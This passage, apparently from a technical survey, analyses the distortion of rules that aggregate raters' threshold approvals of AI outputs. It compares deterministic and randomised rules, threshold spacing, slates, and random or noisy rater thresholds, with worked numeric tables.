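| 0.1 | 0.033 | 33 | 333 | 90.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 100 | 1,005 | 99.0% |
| 0 | 0.010 | 199 | 19,999 | 100% |

Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the worst-case loss by two thirds, but in the easy case it cuts the welfare lost from about half to a tenth. A weight of 0.1 looks like the better choice unless the designer expects something close to the worst case most of the time. A weight of 0.01 is worth using only on long lists. With 100 outputs, its guarantee is no better than that of a random pick, but with 10,000 it improves on the deterministic rule by a factor of about 20.

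The threshold $\tau$ has to change with the weight $p$. When almost nobody approves anything and the best output is worth just under $\tau$ to everyone, the rule gets only $pn/m$ and loses a factor of $m\tau/p$. With 100 outputs and a threshold left at 0.1, reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises this factor from 20 to 100. Lowering the threshold to 0.033 as well reduces it to 33.

Ebadian, Latifian and Shah remark that any constant weight $p$, however small, keeps the guarantee at order $\sqrt{m}$. By the formula, the guarantee weakens if the weight shrinks as the list grows, and at $p = 1/m$ it is back to roughly $m$.

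They also describe an adjustment that can only reduce the distortion. If all the raters prefer output A to output B, the rule can transfer B's probability to A. Approvals establish this preference when everyone approves A and nobody approves B. In the easy case above, every other output's probability moves to the unanimous favourite, so the adjusted rule always picks it. But a single dissenting rater blocks the transfer, so the adjustment will seldom help when there are many raters.

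A more flexible remedy is to compute the lottery from the reports by linear programming, as Benadè and colleagues do for deterministic choices. For rankings, Boutilier and colleagues find the lottery with the smallest worst-case loss by solving one linear program, whose size grows in proportion to $nm^2$. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues point out that the method works whenever linear constraints describe the possible utilities. Approvals meet this condition because each one places a utility above or below $\tau$. At a threshold of $1/\sqrt{m}$, the computed lottery's guarantee is never worse than $2\sqrt{m}$, because the half-and-half lottery is one of the candidates, and it can be far better when the reports are lopsided. However, the resulting probabilities are harder to explain than a coin toss.

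These guarantees are averages over the rule's draws. The half-and-half rule may well return something nobody wants for a single prompt. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, argue that randomized rules suit the frequent, low-stakes decisions common in AI applications better than they suit rare, important elections. Over thousands of prompts, good and bad draws even out for the group. That argument applies to a deployed chatbot only if it samples from a suitable lottery after training.

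### Approvals compared with full rankings

Asking one approval question per output collects much less information than a full ranking. A hundred yes-or-no answers carry at most 100 bits, while a complete ranking of 100 outputs takes about 525. Even so, under the best possible rules, welfare loss grows no faster with approvals than with rankings, up to a constant factor.

| Report from each rater | Deterministic rules | Randomised rules |
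|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | $m^2$ | $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Approvals at one well-placed threshold | $m$ | $\sqrt{m}$ |

The advantage for deterministic rules arises because a ranking doesn't show how much raters value their second choice. Suppose the raters form 99 equal groups, each with a different favourite among outputs 1 to 99, and everyone ranks output 100 second. A rule that chooses output 100 may produce zero welfare, since all the raters may put their whole point on their favourites. If the rule chooses output 1 instead, the group that ranks it first may value all 100 outputs equally, at 0.01, while everyone else values their favourite and output 100 at 0.5 each. Output 100 then has 4,901 times the welfare of output 1. Approvals at a threshold of 0.01 distinguish these cases, because output 100 gets no approvals in the first and everyone's approval in the second.

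For randomised rules, a single approval threshold does not improve the order of the worst-case loss compared with rankings. Boutilier and colleagues proved that any randomised rule using rankings can lose a factor of at least $\sqrt{m}/3$, where $m$ is the number of outputs, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues note that the same proof gives $\sqrt{m}/2$. With 100 outputs and 100 raters, the proof divides the raters into ten groups of ten, each with its own favourite. At least one of these ten favourites is chosen with probability at most 1/10. Its ten supporters may each put their whole point on it, while the other 90 raters spread theirs equally over all the outputs. That favourite then has welfare 10.9, against 0.9 for every other output, and the rule loses a factor of about 5.7.

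Approvals at 0.1 would solve the problem in this example, since the 90 indifferent raters would approve nothing and the ten enthusiasts would decide the count. But approvals leave out important information in other cases, such as the empty reports and the ten equally approved outputs in the lower-bound argument, and the losses there are of the same order.

The best proven constants are also the same. The Stable Lottery Rule, which Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues used to settle the order for rankings, has a guarantee of $2\sqrt{m}$ as well. Half of the time, it too picks an output uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a shortlist of $\sqrt{m}$ outputs and picks one of them at random. The difficult part is choosing the distribution over shortlists, because for every output, the average number of raters who prefer it to every output on the shortlist must be below $n/\sqrt{m}$. The proof that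 such a distribution exists relies on the minimax theorem from game theory.

Simpler rules for rankings have weaker guarantees. Boutilier and colleagues analysed a rule that gives an output $1/k$ points whenever a rater ranks it in place $k$. Half the time, the rule picks an output with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it picks uniformly at random. For $m$ outputs, it guarantees a distortion of at most $2\sqrt{m(\ln m + 1)}$, which is about 47 for 100 outputs, compared with 20 for approvals and a coin toss. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues studied rules that select a shortlist deterministically and then pick uniformly from it. They proved that every such rule has a distortion of at least order $m^{2/3}$, whatever the length of the shortlist.

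## How additional rating levels reduce the loss

In the first example, with ten raters and four outputs, a threshold of 0.25 produced identical reports for two very different sets of utilities. A second threshold at 0.5 distinguishes them. Each rater's report gives an output a virtual utility, here the bottom of the level the rater placed it in, and the sum of these is the output's virtual welfare. In the first table, six raters place A in the middle level and four place B in the top one, so A's virtual welfare is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 and B's is 4 × 0.5 = 2. In the second table, the six place A in the top level and the four place B in the middle, which gives A 3 and B 1. In both tables, the output with the highest virtual welfare is the best one.

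### The guarantee for t thresholds

For $t$ common thresholds, Latifian and colleagues choose a number $\delta > 1$ and set the thresholds at $1/\delta,\ 1/\delta^2,\ \dots,\ 1/\delta^t$. The top of each level is then $\delta$ times its bottom, so a virtual utility is too low by a factor of at most $\delta$. The exception is the lowest level, where every utility below the last threshold $\tau_t$ counts as 0. The proof for one threshold carries over almost unchanged. If $w$ has the highest virtual welfare and $x^*$ the highest true welfare, then

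$$\mathrm{SW}(w) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\delta}\big(\mathrm{SW}(x^*) - n\tau_t\big).$$

The deterministic rule picks $w$ and sets its last threshold to $1/(2m)$, which requires $\delta = (2m)^{1/t}$. This leaves at most half of the optimal welfare uncounted, so the distortion is at most $2(2m)^{1/t}$.

The randomised rule uses $\delta = m^{1/(t+1)}$. It picks $w$ with probability 1/2 and a uniformly random output otherwise. The random branch again compensates exactly for the uncounted utility, because $\tau_t/\delta = 1/m$, and the distortion is at most $2m^{1/(t+1)}$. With $t = 1$, the two bounds reduce to the earlier $4m$ and $2\sqrt{m}$.

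The loss under a randomised rule with $t$ thresholds has the same order of growth as the loss under a deterministic rule with $t+1$. Given the spacing of the thresholds, the randomised rule's next one would lie at $1/\delta^{t+1} = 1/m$. The designer would learn from an approval at that level only that an output is worth at least the rater's average. Picking an output uniformly at random already achieves that average in expectation, without asking raters anything, so randomisation can replace the lowest threshold.

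### Why the thresholds are spaced by equal ratios

With 100 outputs and four thresholds, the deterministic rule has $\delta = 200^{1/4} \approx 3.76$, which puts the thresholds at about 0.266, 0.071, 0.019 and 0.005. Suppose every rater places A and B in the level between 0.071 and 0.266, and the other 98 outputs between 0.005 and 0.019. If the rule picks A, every rater may value A at 0.071, B at just under 0.266 and each of the others at about 0.007, which gives B nearly 3.76 times the welfare of A. If the rule picks B, these two values may be reversed. Picking any of the other 98 outputs risks a larger loss.

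The same construction works in any level, so a wide ratio anywhere on the scale is costly. Latifian and colleagues prove that if two neighbouring thresholds differ by a factor of $R$, counting only the part of the gap above $1/(m-1)$, every deterministic rule can lose a factor of at least $R - 1$. The ratios between neighbours, starting from the maximum utility of 1, multiply to

$$\frac{1}{\tau_1}\cdot\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}\cdots\frac{\tau_{t-1}}{\tau_t} \;=\; \frac{1}{\tau_t}.$$

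The last threshold must be at most $1/(m-1)$, because above that value a deterministic rule loses its guarantee on empty reports. The product of the $t$ ratios is therefore at least $m-1$, so the largest ratio is at least $(m-1)^{1/t}$. The largest ratio is minimised when all $t$ ratios are equal.

With a randomised rule, the lowest threshold $\tau_t$ can be higher, because the rule loses only a finite factor, about $m\tau_t$, if everyone places every output in the lowest level. Lowering $\tau_t$ reduces this loss but widens the range that the other levels must cover, so at least one of them must span a ratio of $\tau_t^{-1/t}$ or more. A wide level causes a loss even under a lottery, because raters may place many outputs in it and the valuable one may have the smallest chance of being chosen. The two losses balance at $\tau_t = m^{-t/(t+1)}$, where both are $m^{1/(t+1)}$.

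These lower bounds hold for every choice of common thresholds, so for a single output, non-geometric thresholds could improve only the constants. Latifian and colleagues list such thresholds among their open questions.

### Ten thousand outputs

The following table applies the formulas to $m = 10{,}000$. The two columns headed "order" leave out constants, and the two headed "guarantee" give the proven upper bounds.

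| Thresholds $t$ | Deterministic order | Randomised order | Ratio of the two | Deterministic guarantee | Randomised guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unbounded | 10,000 | – | none | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 40,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 283 | 43 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 10 | 2.2 | 54 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 24 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.04 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Until the table skips to 14 thresholds, each entry in the deterministic order column equals the randomised entry one row higher. With $t$ thresholds, the ratio between the columns is $m^{1/(t(t+1))}$. The exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20 as $t$ rises from 1 to 4, so most of the advantage of randomising disappears with the second threshold.

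For 10,000 outputs, the loss from full rankings is of order 100 million with deterministic aggregation and 100 with randomised aggregation. With two thresholds, which give three rating levels, the randomised order is 21.5, even though the ratings carry at most about 15,850 bits, less than a seventh of what a full ranking carries.

With $\log_2 m$ thresholds, rounded up, the loss no longer grows with the length of the list. Latifian and colleagues give constants of 8 for the deterministic rule and 4 for the randomised one. The formula for the deterministic rule reaches 8 only for a list of two outputs and approaches 4 as the list gets longer, so for long lists the proven difference between the two rules nearly vanishes.

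The orders of growth also suggest a larger gap at a particular $m$ than anyone has proved. A deterministic rule with $t$ thresholds loses at least $(m-1)^{1/t} - 1$ in the worst case. For 10,000 outputs, that lower bound is about 99 at $t = 2$, well above the randomised guarantee of 43. At $t = 3$ the bound is 20.5, just above the guarantee of 20. At $t = 4$ it is 9.0, below the guarantee of 12.6, so a deterministic rule might match the randomised one. With four thresholds, a list would need nearly two million outputs before these bounds guaranteed that randomising helps.

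### A five-level scale

Many rating forms have five levels. Spacing them evenly, with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, is a poor choice when a rater's utilities add up to 1 over 100 outputs. The rater can value at most five outputs at 0.2 or more, and at most one at 0.6 or more. Within each of the top four levels, utilities differ by at most a factor of 2, while every utility below 0.2 receives the same lowest rating.

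The lowest threshold, 0.2, is well above $1/(m-1)$, so a deterministic rule has unbounded loss. If everyone gives every output the lowest rating, a randomised rule can lose a factor of nearly $m\tau_t$, which is 20 here. The published lemma gives only 10 because it has to cover slates of any size. The thresholds at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have no effect on this case. A single threshold at 0.1 with a coin toss limits the loss to a factor of 20, so four evenly spaced thresholds cannot improve on one well-placed threshold.

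Moving only the lowest threshold does not help much. If the designer spaces the levels evenly between 0.01 and 1, the thresholds are about 0.01, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.75. The ratio between the lowest two is almost 26, and a deterministic rule can lose a factor that large. A lottery does only slightly better. If all the raters place the same 75 outputs between 0.01 and 0.26, the lottery chooses at least one of them with probability at most 1/75. If that output is worth nearly 0.26 to every rater and the other 74 are worth only 0.01 each, the lottery loses a factor of about 19.

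Geometric thresholds do far better with the same five levels.

| Four thresholds for 100 outputs | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | unbounded | at least 20 |
| 0.01, 0.26, 0.51, 0.75 | at least about 26 | at least about 19 |
| 0.005, 0.019, 0.071, 0.266 | at most 7.5 | – |
| 0.025, 0.063, 0.158, 0.398 | – | at most 5.0 |

If a rater divides 1,000 points among the options, the deterministic thresholds are 5, 19, 71 and 266 points. The top level then includes everything from a strong favourite to an output with about a quarter of the points, which would surprise anyone used to reserving five stars for perfection. The case for this spacing depends on measuring loss as a ratio, and even spacing is easier to justify when a designer measures loss as a difference.

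Further thresholds also change how much randomness the rule needs. For a general weight $p$ on the random branch, the same proof gives a guarantee of $\delta/(1-p)$ with

$$\delta = \left(\frac{(1-p)\,m}{p}\right)^{1/(t+1)}.$$

This guarantee is smallest at $p = 1/(t+1)$, which is a fair coin when there is one threshold. With four thresholds, picking at random one time in five instead of half the time lowers the guarantee for 100 outputs from 5.0 to 4.1. With more thresholds, using less randomness also raises the guarantee by less.

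| Weight $p$ on the random branch | Guarantee with one threshold, 100 outputs | Guarantee with four thresholds, 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 46 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 6.4 |

A designer with a five-level scale can therefore follow the ratings 95% of the time and still have a better guarantee than the published half-and-half rule. The thresholds needed for this guarantee depend on how often the designer follows the ratings, and at 95% they are about 0.22, 0.049, 0.011 and 0.0024.

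Lowering the deterministic rule's last threshold from $1/(2m)$ to $1/((t+1)m)$, here from 0.005 to 0.002, also improves its guarantee from 7.5 to 5.9. A designer who dislikes lotteries can also add a sixth level, for which the published deterministic formula gives 5.8. Because the guarantees are so close, the choice between a lottery and one more level probably depends less on the worst case than on whether raters can apply the extra level consistently.

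### Other uses of the same effort

Before the 2026 bounds, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) analysed ballots with several thresholds in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*. They spaced the thresholds geometrically from $1/m^2$ to 1, and their deterministic rule with $\ell$ thresholds has a distortion of order $m^{2/\ell}$. For 10,000 outputs and four thresholds, this is 100, compared with order 10 for Latifian and colleagues' rule. Most of the difference comes from the thresholds far below $1/m$. Utilities that low add little to the best output's welfare, so distinguishing among them helps little.

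Mandal and colleagues argued that adding thresholds is an inefficient way to reduce the loss, if efficiency is measured by the number of bits each rater reports. One of their ballots asks each rater only for their favourite of the $m$ outputs and its approximate value, on a geometric scale with about $\log_2 m$ levels. Choosing the output with the highest total of these values guarantees a distortion of at most about $2m$. A ballot on which raters approve every output worth at least $1/m$ has almost the same guarantee, $2m-1$. For 10,000 outputs, the first ballot takes about 17 bits per rater and the second takes up to 10,000.

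Longer ballots of this kind ask each rater for approximate values of their top few outputs. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff proved in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* that these ballots are close to the best possible. If everyone answers the same fixed question, guaranteeing a distortion of $d$ takes $m/d$ bits per rater, up to logarithmic factors. This lower bound holds even for rules that choose an output at random, and a deterministic rule matches it, so randomising brings no significant benefit once the designer is free to choose the best ballot.

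The gap between $m^{1/t}$ and $m^{1/(t+1)}$ thus comes from using threshold ratings, which give the designer little information for the number of bits they use. A designer who can change the form may gain more by asking a better question than by randomising the aggregation. However, bits are a poor measure of human effort, and Mandal and colleagues themselves call them "an extremely crude measure" of the burden on voters. A rater needs few bits to report the best of 10,000 outputs but has to read a great deal to find it. Raters can give stars to one output at a time, but if a threshold is defined as a share of the rater's total utility, they still need some idea of the whole list.

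### Showing a user several answers

A system can also return a slate of $k$ outputs. What a slate is worth to a rater depends on how the rater uses it. Someone who needs one good answer gets the utility of the best output shown, whereas someone collecting ideas may benefit from all of them. Latifian and colleagues cover both cases, along with many in between, by treating the value of a slate as a norm of the utilities in it (a measure of the combined size of several numbers). For all of these, the deterministic guarantee stays at $2(2m)^{1/t}$, and the randomised one becomes

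$$2\min\left\{m^{1/(t+1)},\ \frac{m}{k}\right\}.$$

The term $m/k$ arises because a random slate contains any given output with probability $k/m$. It lowers the bound only when $k$ exceeds $m^{t/(t+1)}$. With 100 candidate outputs, this requires a slate of more than 10 outputs for one threshold and at least 40 for four thresholds. Forty answers are too many to show a user, so for slates of a practical size the guarantee is the same as for a single answer.

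A user is surely better off with four answers to choose from than with one, but distortion may not fall, because it compares the slate with the best slate of the same size, which also improves. Suppose eight raters judge 100 outputs at a threshold of 0.01, and each approves a separate set of 12. A deterministic rule shows four outputs, which can come from at most four of the sets. Each rater may have a favourite worth 0.89 that the rule left out, and value the other 11 approved outputs at 0.01 each. If only the best answer shown counts for each rater, the slate yields at most 0.04 in total, while a slate of four favourites yields 3.56. The loss is a factor of 89, the same as when the rule and its benchmark each have a single output.

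For raters who care only about the best answer shown, Latifian and colleagues prove that no rule improves on these orders. The deterministic loss stays at order $m^{1/t}$ even if the slate contains half of all the outputs, and the randomised bound is tight for slates of every size. For raters who benefit from several answers, the upper and lower bounds match only when the slate size stays fixed as the number of outputs grows. For some kinds of slate utility, finding the slate with the highest virtual welfare can be computationally hard, a problem that does not arise with a single output.

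Larger slates do reduce the loss when the designer can change the ballot. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff found that when all raters answer the same question, chosen optimally, with a fixed number of bits each, the distortion falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the slate size. They too count only the best output in the slate, and they note that the improvement is not obvious in advance, because the benchmark rises with $k$.

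### The same gap in matching

The difference between $t$ and $t+1$ in the exponent first appeared in a different problem. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching*, Latifian and Voudouris (2024) studied how to assign $n$ items to $n$ people, one each, when the people report only threshold levels. Their motivating example is conference peer review, where reviewers say whether they are eager, willing or unwilling to handle each paper. With $t$ thresholds, the best possible distortion is of order $n^{1/t}$ for deterministic methods and $n^{1/(t+1)}$ for randomised ones. For 1,000 papers and two thresholds, these are about 32 and 10, ignoring constant factors.

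The method is also closely related. The deterministic mechanism computes the assignment with the largest total virtual utility, and the randomised one does this half the time and otherwise draws an assignment at random. The comparison between one threshold and full rankings gives the same result as in voting. The same orders of growth hold when people can take several items and items come in several copies, as long as these numbers stay constant as $n$ grows.

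The 2025 journal version suggested voting with several thresholds as further work, and Latifian and colleagues took it up in a 2026 paper. Matching is less relevant to AI outputs than the voting result is. A paper assigned to one reviewer takes up a place in that reviewer's workload, whereas a model can give the same answer to any number of users. If each user could have a separate answer, the system could give every user their favourite, without the conflict that makes assignment difficult.

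## Thresholds that differ between raters

The lower bounds for a common threshold rely on cases where every rater gives the same report to outputs of very different value. If raters have different thresholds, some thresholds will probably fall between the values of two such outputs, and raters with those thresholds will approve only the better one. The reports then contain more information, although each rater still answers only yes or no. How much this helps depends on who chooses the thresholds and whether they are related to what the raters value.

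### One random threshold for everyone

Benadè and colleagues keep a single threshold for all raters but draw it at random before anyone reports. The designer and the raters both know the threshold once it is drawn. To choose one of $m$ outputs, the rule draws one of about $\log_2 m$ thresholds ($1/m, 2/m, 4/m$ and so on up to $1/2$), then picks the output with the most approvals.

Distortion needs a slightly different definition here because the threshold is random. The rule's welfare is averaged over thresholds, and the worst case is then taken over utilities fixed before the threshold is drawn. If an adversary could choose the utilities after seeing the threshold, drawing it at random would have no benefit.

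The loss grows only like $\log m$. The proof is short if we add one more option to the rule, a uniformly random pick, which Benadè and colleagues also include in their general method. Let $m = 2^L$, so there are $L$ thresholds and $L+1$ equally likely options.

1. As in the proof for a fixed threshold $\tau$, the most-approved output has a welfare of at least $\tau$ times the number of raters who approve the best output $x^*$.
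2. Take a rater who values $x^*$ at $u$. The thresholds double from one to the next, so those that do not exceed $u$ add up to at least $u - 1/m$. Summed over all raters and thresholds, the guaranteed welfare is at least $\mathrm{SW}(x^*) - n/m$.
3. The random pick adds $n/m$, which is exactly the missing amount.

The expected welfare is thus at least $\mathrm{SW}(x^*)/(L+1)$, and the distortion is at most $\log_2 m + 1$. For 1,024 outputs this bound is 11. No fixed threshold can guarantee a distortion below about 16, even with a lottery over outputs. If every rater reported on all ten thresholds, the distortion would be bounded by a constant. Asking about only one threshold, drawn at random, raises the bound by a factor of order $\log m$ but requires only one yes-or-no answer per output.

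In participatory budgeting, projects have different costs and share a budget. Benadè and colleagues' rule must then include a guess about which range of costs matters, and their upper bound rises to order $\log^2 m$. They also prove that no rule with a shared random threshold can guarantee a loss below order $\log m / \log\log m$, even for a single output. For the proof, they divide the range of utilities into enough bands that at least one rarely contains the threshold. All raters place about $\log m$ outputs in that band, and one of these is worth about $\log m$ times as much as the others. When the threshold falls outside the band, each rater approves either all of these outputs or none of them.

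### A separate random threshold for each rater

That counterexample fails if each rater has a different threshold, because some thresholds will then fall inside the band. *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* (Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh, 2018) draws a threshold $T_i$ for each rater $i$ independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The designer tells each rater their threshold and counts the approvals.

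Rater $i$ approves output $x$ if $T_i \le u_i(x)$. A uniform number between 0 and 1 is at most $u_i(x)$ with probability exactly $u_i(x)$. If $a(x)$ is the number of approvals, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a(x)] \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr[T_i \le u_i(x)] \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x) \;=\; \mathrm{SW}(x).$$

The approval count is an unbiased estimate of social welfare. A rater who values an output at 0.9 approves it nine times as often as one who values it at 0.1, so the totals reflect strength of preference, which a common threshold conceals. With enough raters, the counts come close to their expected values, and the most-approved output has close to the highest welfare.

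The number of raters needed follows from standard bounds on sums of independent yes-or-no answers. Suppose an output $x$ has at most $1-\varepsilon$ times the welfare of $x^*$. For $x$ to win, either the count of $x^*$ must fall to $(1-\varepsilon/2)\,\mathrm{SW}(x^*)$ or below, or the count of $x$ must rise at least that high. Each of these has a probability of at most $\exp(-\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{SW}(x^*)/8)$. There are at most $m$ such events, and under unit-sum normalisation $\mathrm{SW}(x^*) \ge n/m$. The probability that any output this poor wins is therefore at most $m\exp(-\varepsilon^2 n/(8m))$, which is no more than $\eta$ if

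$$n \;\ge\; \frac{8m}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{m}{\eta}.$$

For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, this is of order $m\log m$. The table below uses $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, so the winner has at least half the best welfare nine times out of ten.

| Outputs | Raters who judge every output | Loss at most, separate random thresholds | Loss at most, common threshold and coin toss | Loss at most, common threshold, deterministic |
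|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 472 | 2.2 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,474 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 19 |
| 100 | 22,105 | 2.2 | 20 | 199 |

Adding raters brings the loss in the third column as close to 1 as the designer likes, but does not improve the last two columns. The rule behind the third column is deterministic once the raters have reported, so randomising the question put to raters reduces the loss more than randomising the decision.

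The numbers of raters are for the hardest case, in which even the best output is worth only $1/m$ to the average rater. If the best of 100 outputs has an average utility of 0.2, the same calculation requires 1,105 raters. Choosing a single output takes far fewer raters than Bhaskar and colleagues' own theorem suggests. That theorem covers arbitrary sets of projects within a budget, and its guarantee for 100 options is informative only with more than five billion voters.

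When thresholds differ between raters, small panels are a problem because they collect few approvals. A rater who values 100 outputs equally, at 0.01 each, approves none of them 99% of the time and all of them 1% of the time. A rater approves only one output on average, whatever their utilities, because the approval probabilities add up to 1. A panel of ten would therefore produce about ten approvals from 1,000 answers. The common-threshold guarantees, by contrast, hold for a panel of any size.

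Bhaskar and colleagues also describe a version in which each rater answers one question about one output. The designer divides the raters into $m$ groups, assigns one output to each group, and again draws a separate threshold for each rater. Each output receives $n/m$ answers, so the number of raters needed rises to order $m^2\log m$. The total number of labels stays the same, at about 2.2 million for 100 outputs in the table's setting.

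### Randomness in the votes

Caragiannis and Procaccia had earlier obtained an unbiased count by having the voters randomise. Each voter is a software agent that votes for one alternative, chosen with probability equal to the agent's utility for it. The designer knows neither the utilities nor the draws, but the expected number of votes for an alternative again equals its welfare. The loss is bounded by a constant once there are about $m\log m$ agents, and approaches 1 as their number grows further. With only $m$ agents it can still be of order $\sqrt{m/\log m}$, and with two agents it can be at least $(m+1)/2$.

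A programmer can make an agent vote this way, but a person can't easily choose an answer with probability 0.37. With random thresholds, the designer supplies the randomness and the person only has to judge whether the output would get at least 370 of 1,000 points. Randomised votes can also let output B beat output A by chance, even if everyone values A above B. With thresholds, anyone who approves B also approves A in that case, so B can never get more approvals than A.

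Mandal and colleagues separate randomness in the question from randomness in the choice of output. If everyone answers the same fixed question and the answer takes at most $\log_2 m$ bits, no rule, even a lottery, can guarantee a loss below order $m$. With a randomly drawn question about a small random subset of the outputs, a deterministic choice reduces the order only modestly, to $m\log\log m/\log m$, but needs fewer bits. They also prove that a loss of $d$ requires at least order $m/d^3$ bits per voter, even when the question is random. This lower bound assumes that all voters answer the same question, so it does not contradict Bhaskar and colleagues' result with single yes-or-no answers. Most of the benefit of random questions comes from asking different people different ones.

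Bhaskar and colleagues name two weaknesses of their approach. Raters need an explicit sense of their utilities, and they can gain by lying. Someone who values their favourite output at 0.5 and draws a threshold of 0.6 would withhold approval if they were honest, but they can improve the output's chances by approving it. If everyone always approved their favourite, the count of approvals would no longer estimate welfare. Annotators who will never use the model have less reason to lie than residents voting on a local park, but they may also take less care in deciding whether an answer deserves 500 points or 600.

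### Thresholds that raters choose themselves

The approval count does not use the thresholds' values, so it would work just as well if the designer had never seen them, provided they were uniformly distributed and unrelated to the utilities. With a plain thumbs-up button, each rater sets their own threshold. These thresholds will differ, but they probably will not be uniformly distributed.

Let $G(u)$ be the probability that a rater approves an output worth $u$ to them. If each rater has a fixed private threshold, independent of their utilities, $G(u)$ is the share of thresholds at or below $u$. It can also include noise in the answers. Some approvals may occur even at a utility of 0, so let

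$$h(u) = G(u) - G(0)$$

be the part of the approval probability that depends on utility. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, without having to add up to 1, and that $a \le h(u)/u \le b$ for every $u$ above 0, with $a$ positive. Write $\overline{h}(x)$ for the average of $h(u_i(x))$ over all raters and $\overline{u}(x)$ for the average utility. With very many raters, the share who approve $x$ is $G(0) + \overline{h}(x)$. The most-approved output $w$ therefore has $\overline{h}(w) \ge \overline{h}(x^*)$, and

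$$b\,\overline{u}(w) \;\ge\; \overline{h}(w) \;\ge\; \overline{h}(x^*) \;\ge\; a\,\overline{u}(x^*).$$

The most-approved output loses at most a factor of $b/a$ in welfare, however many outputs there are. If thresholds are uniform between 0 and 1, then $h(u) = u$, so $a = b = 1$ and nothing is lost. If they are uniform between 0 and 0.5, $h(u)$ reaches 1 at a utility of 0.5 and stays there, so $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and the loss is at most a factor of 2. But if every threshold is at least 0.3, nobody approves an output worth 0 or 0.29, so $a = 0$ and $b/a$ no longer gives a bound.

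The derivation adapts an argument by Gölz and colleagues about pairwise comparisons. They point out that counting votes would give the exact average utility if the probability of an answer were a linear function of utility. When the function is curved, they bound it between two straight lines. The ratio $b/a$ measures how far $G$ is from a straight line.

### When a lottery no longer helps

Suppose raters approve an output of utility $u$ with logistic probability $G(u) = \sigma(\beta u)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The response sharpness $\beta$ sets how strongly approval depends on utility. Take $\beta = 10$ and 100 outputs, 99 of which every rater values at 0.01. For the remaining output, 5% of the raters have utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. Each of the 99 outputs is approved with probability $\sigma(0.1)$, about 52.5%. The remaining output also gets about 52.5% approval,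 because the 5% who value it almost always approve it and the others approve it half the time. Its average utility is 0.05, five times that of any other output.

If each rater gives one label, the answers are independent and each has a 52.5% chance of being an approval, whichever output is the special one, so no rule can do better than guessing. In the worst case, any rule picks the special output with probability at most 1/100, so its expected welfare is about 0.0104 per rater and it loses a factor of 4.8. The bound $b/a$ for this curve is 5.0.

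The same construction works for any $G$. The ordinary outputs get their welfare at the utility where $h(u)/u$ is largest, so they collect many approvals per unit of welfare. The special output gets its welfare where $h(u)/u$ is smallest, and the shares of raters at these utilities make all approval rates equal. If $r = b/a$, every rule, randomised or not, loses at least

$$\frac{r}{1 + (r-1)/m}$$

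in the worst case. This approaches $r$ as the number of outputs grows. Picking the most-approved output already guarantees $r$, so with one label per rater and many outputs, a lottery cannot improve the worst case. The gap between deterministic and randomised rules closes.

"Many" here means many compared with $b/a$. The random pick loses at most a factor of $m$ in expected welfare even without normalisation, because the average output has at least $1/m$ of the best output's welfare. If there are four outputs and $b/a$ is 1,000, the random pick loses at most a factor of 4, while the guarantee for the approval count is only a factor of 1,000. Tossing a coin to choose between the two methods loses at most a factor of twice the smaller of $m$ and $b/a$.

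The lower bound also depends on each rater giving only one label. Gölz and colleagues note that with comparison data, an elaborate rule might use how one person's answers relate to each other to find the special option. In threshold data, a rater who approves one output out of twenty probably has a stricter threshold than someone who approves all twenty, and a rule could use this.

### The position of the curve

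In the example, the logistic curve is centred at a utility of 0, where raters approve half the time. It flattens as utility rises, so $h(u)/u$ is largest near 0 and smallest at 1. This gives $b = \beta/4$ and $a = \sigma(\beta) - 1/2$, and therefore

$$\frac{b}{a} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ unless $\beta$ is small. Gölz and colleagues find the same factor for pairwise comparisons.

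Raters who approve worthless outputs half the time are an odd model of a thumbs-up button. It seems more natural to centre the curve at 0.5, with $G(u) = \sigma(\beta(u - 0.5))$. For a large $\beta$, such raters nearly always reject outputs worth much less than 0.5 and approve those worth much more. The curve is then almost flat near 0, where its slope is

$$a \;=\; \frac{\beta e^{-\beta/2}}{(1+e^{-\beta/2})^2}.$$

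The ratio $h(u)/u$ peaks at a value of $u$ somewhat above 0.5, and its maximum is always below 2. The loss therefore grows roughly like $2e^{\beta/2}/\beta$, which is exponential in $\beta$.

| Response sharpness $\beta$ | Loss at most, curve centred at 0 | Loss at most, curve centred at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 10.0 | about 1,630 |

The position of the threshold hardly matters when raters are noisy, but it matters a great deal when they are consistent. A very large $\beta$ at 0.5 is the same as a common threshold of 0.5. Noise in the answers has the same effect as a spread of thresholds, and with one label per rater we cannot tell the two apart. In both cases, some raters approve outputs of low value, and how many do so depends on the output's value.

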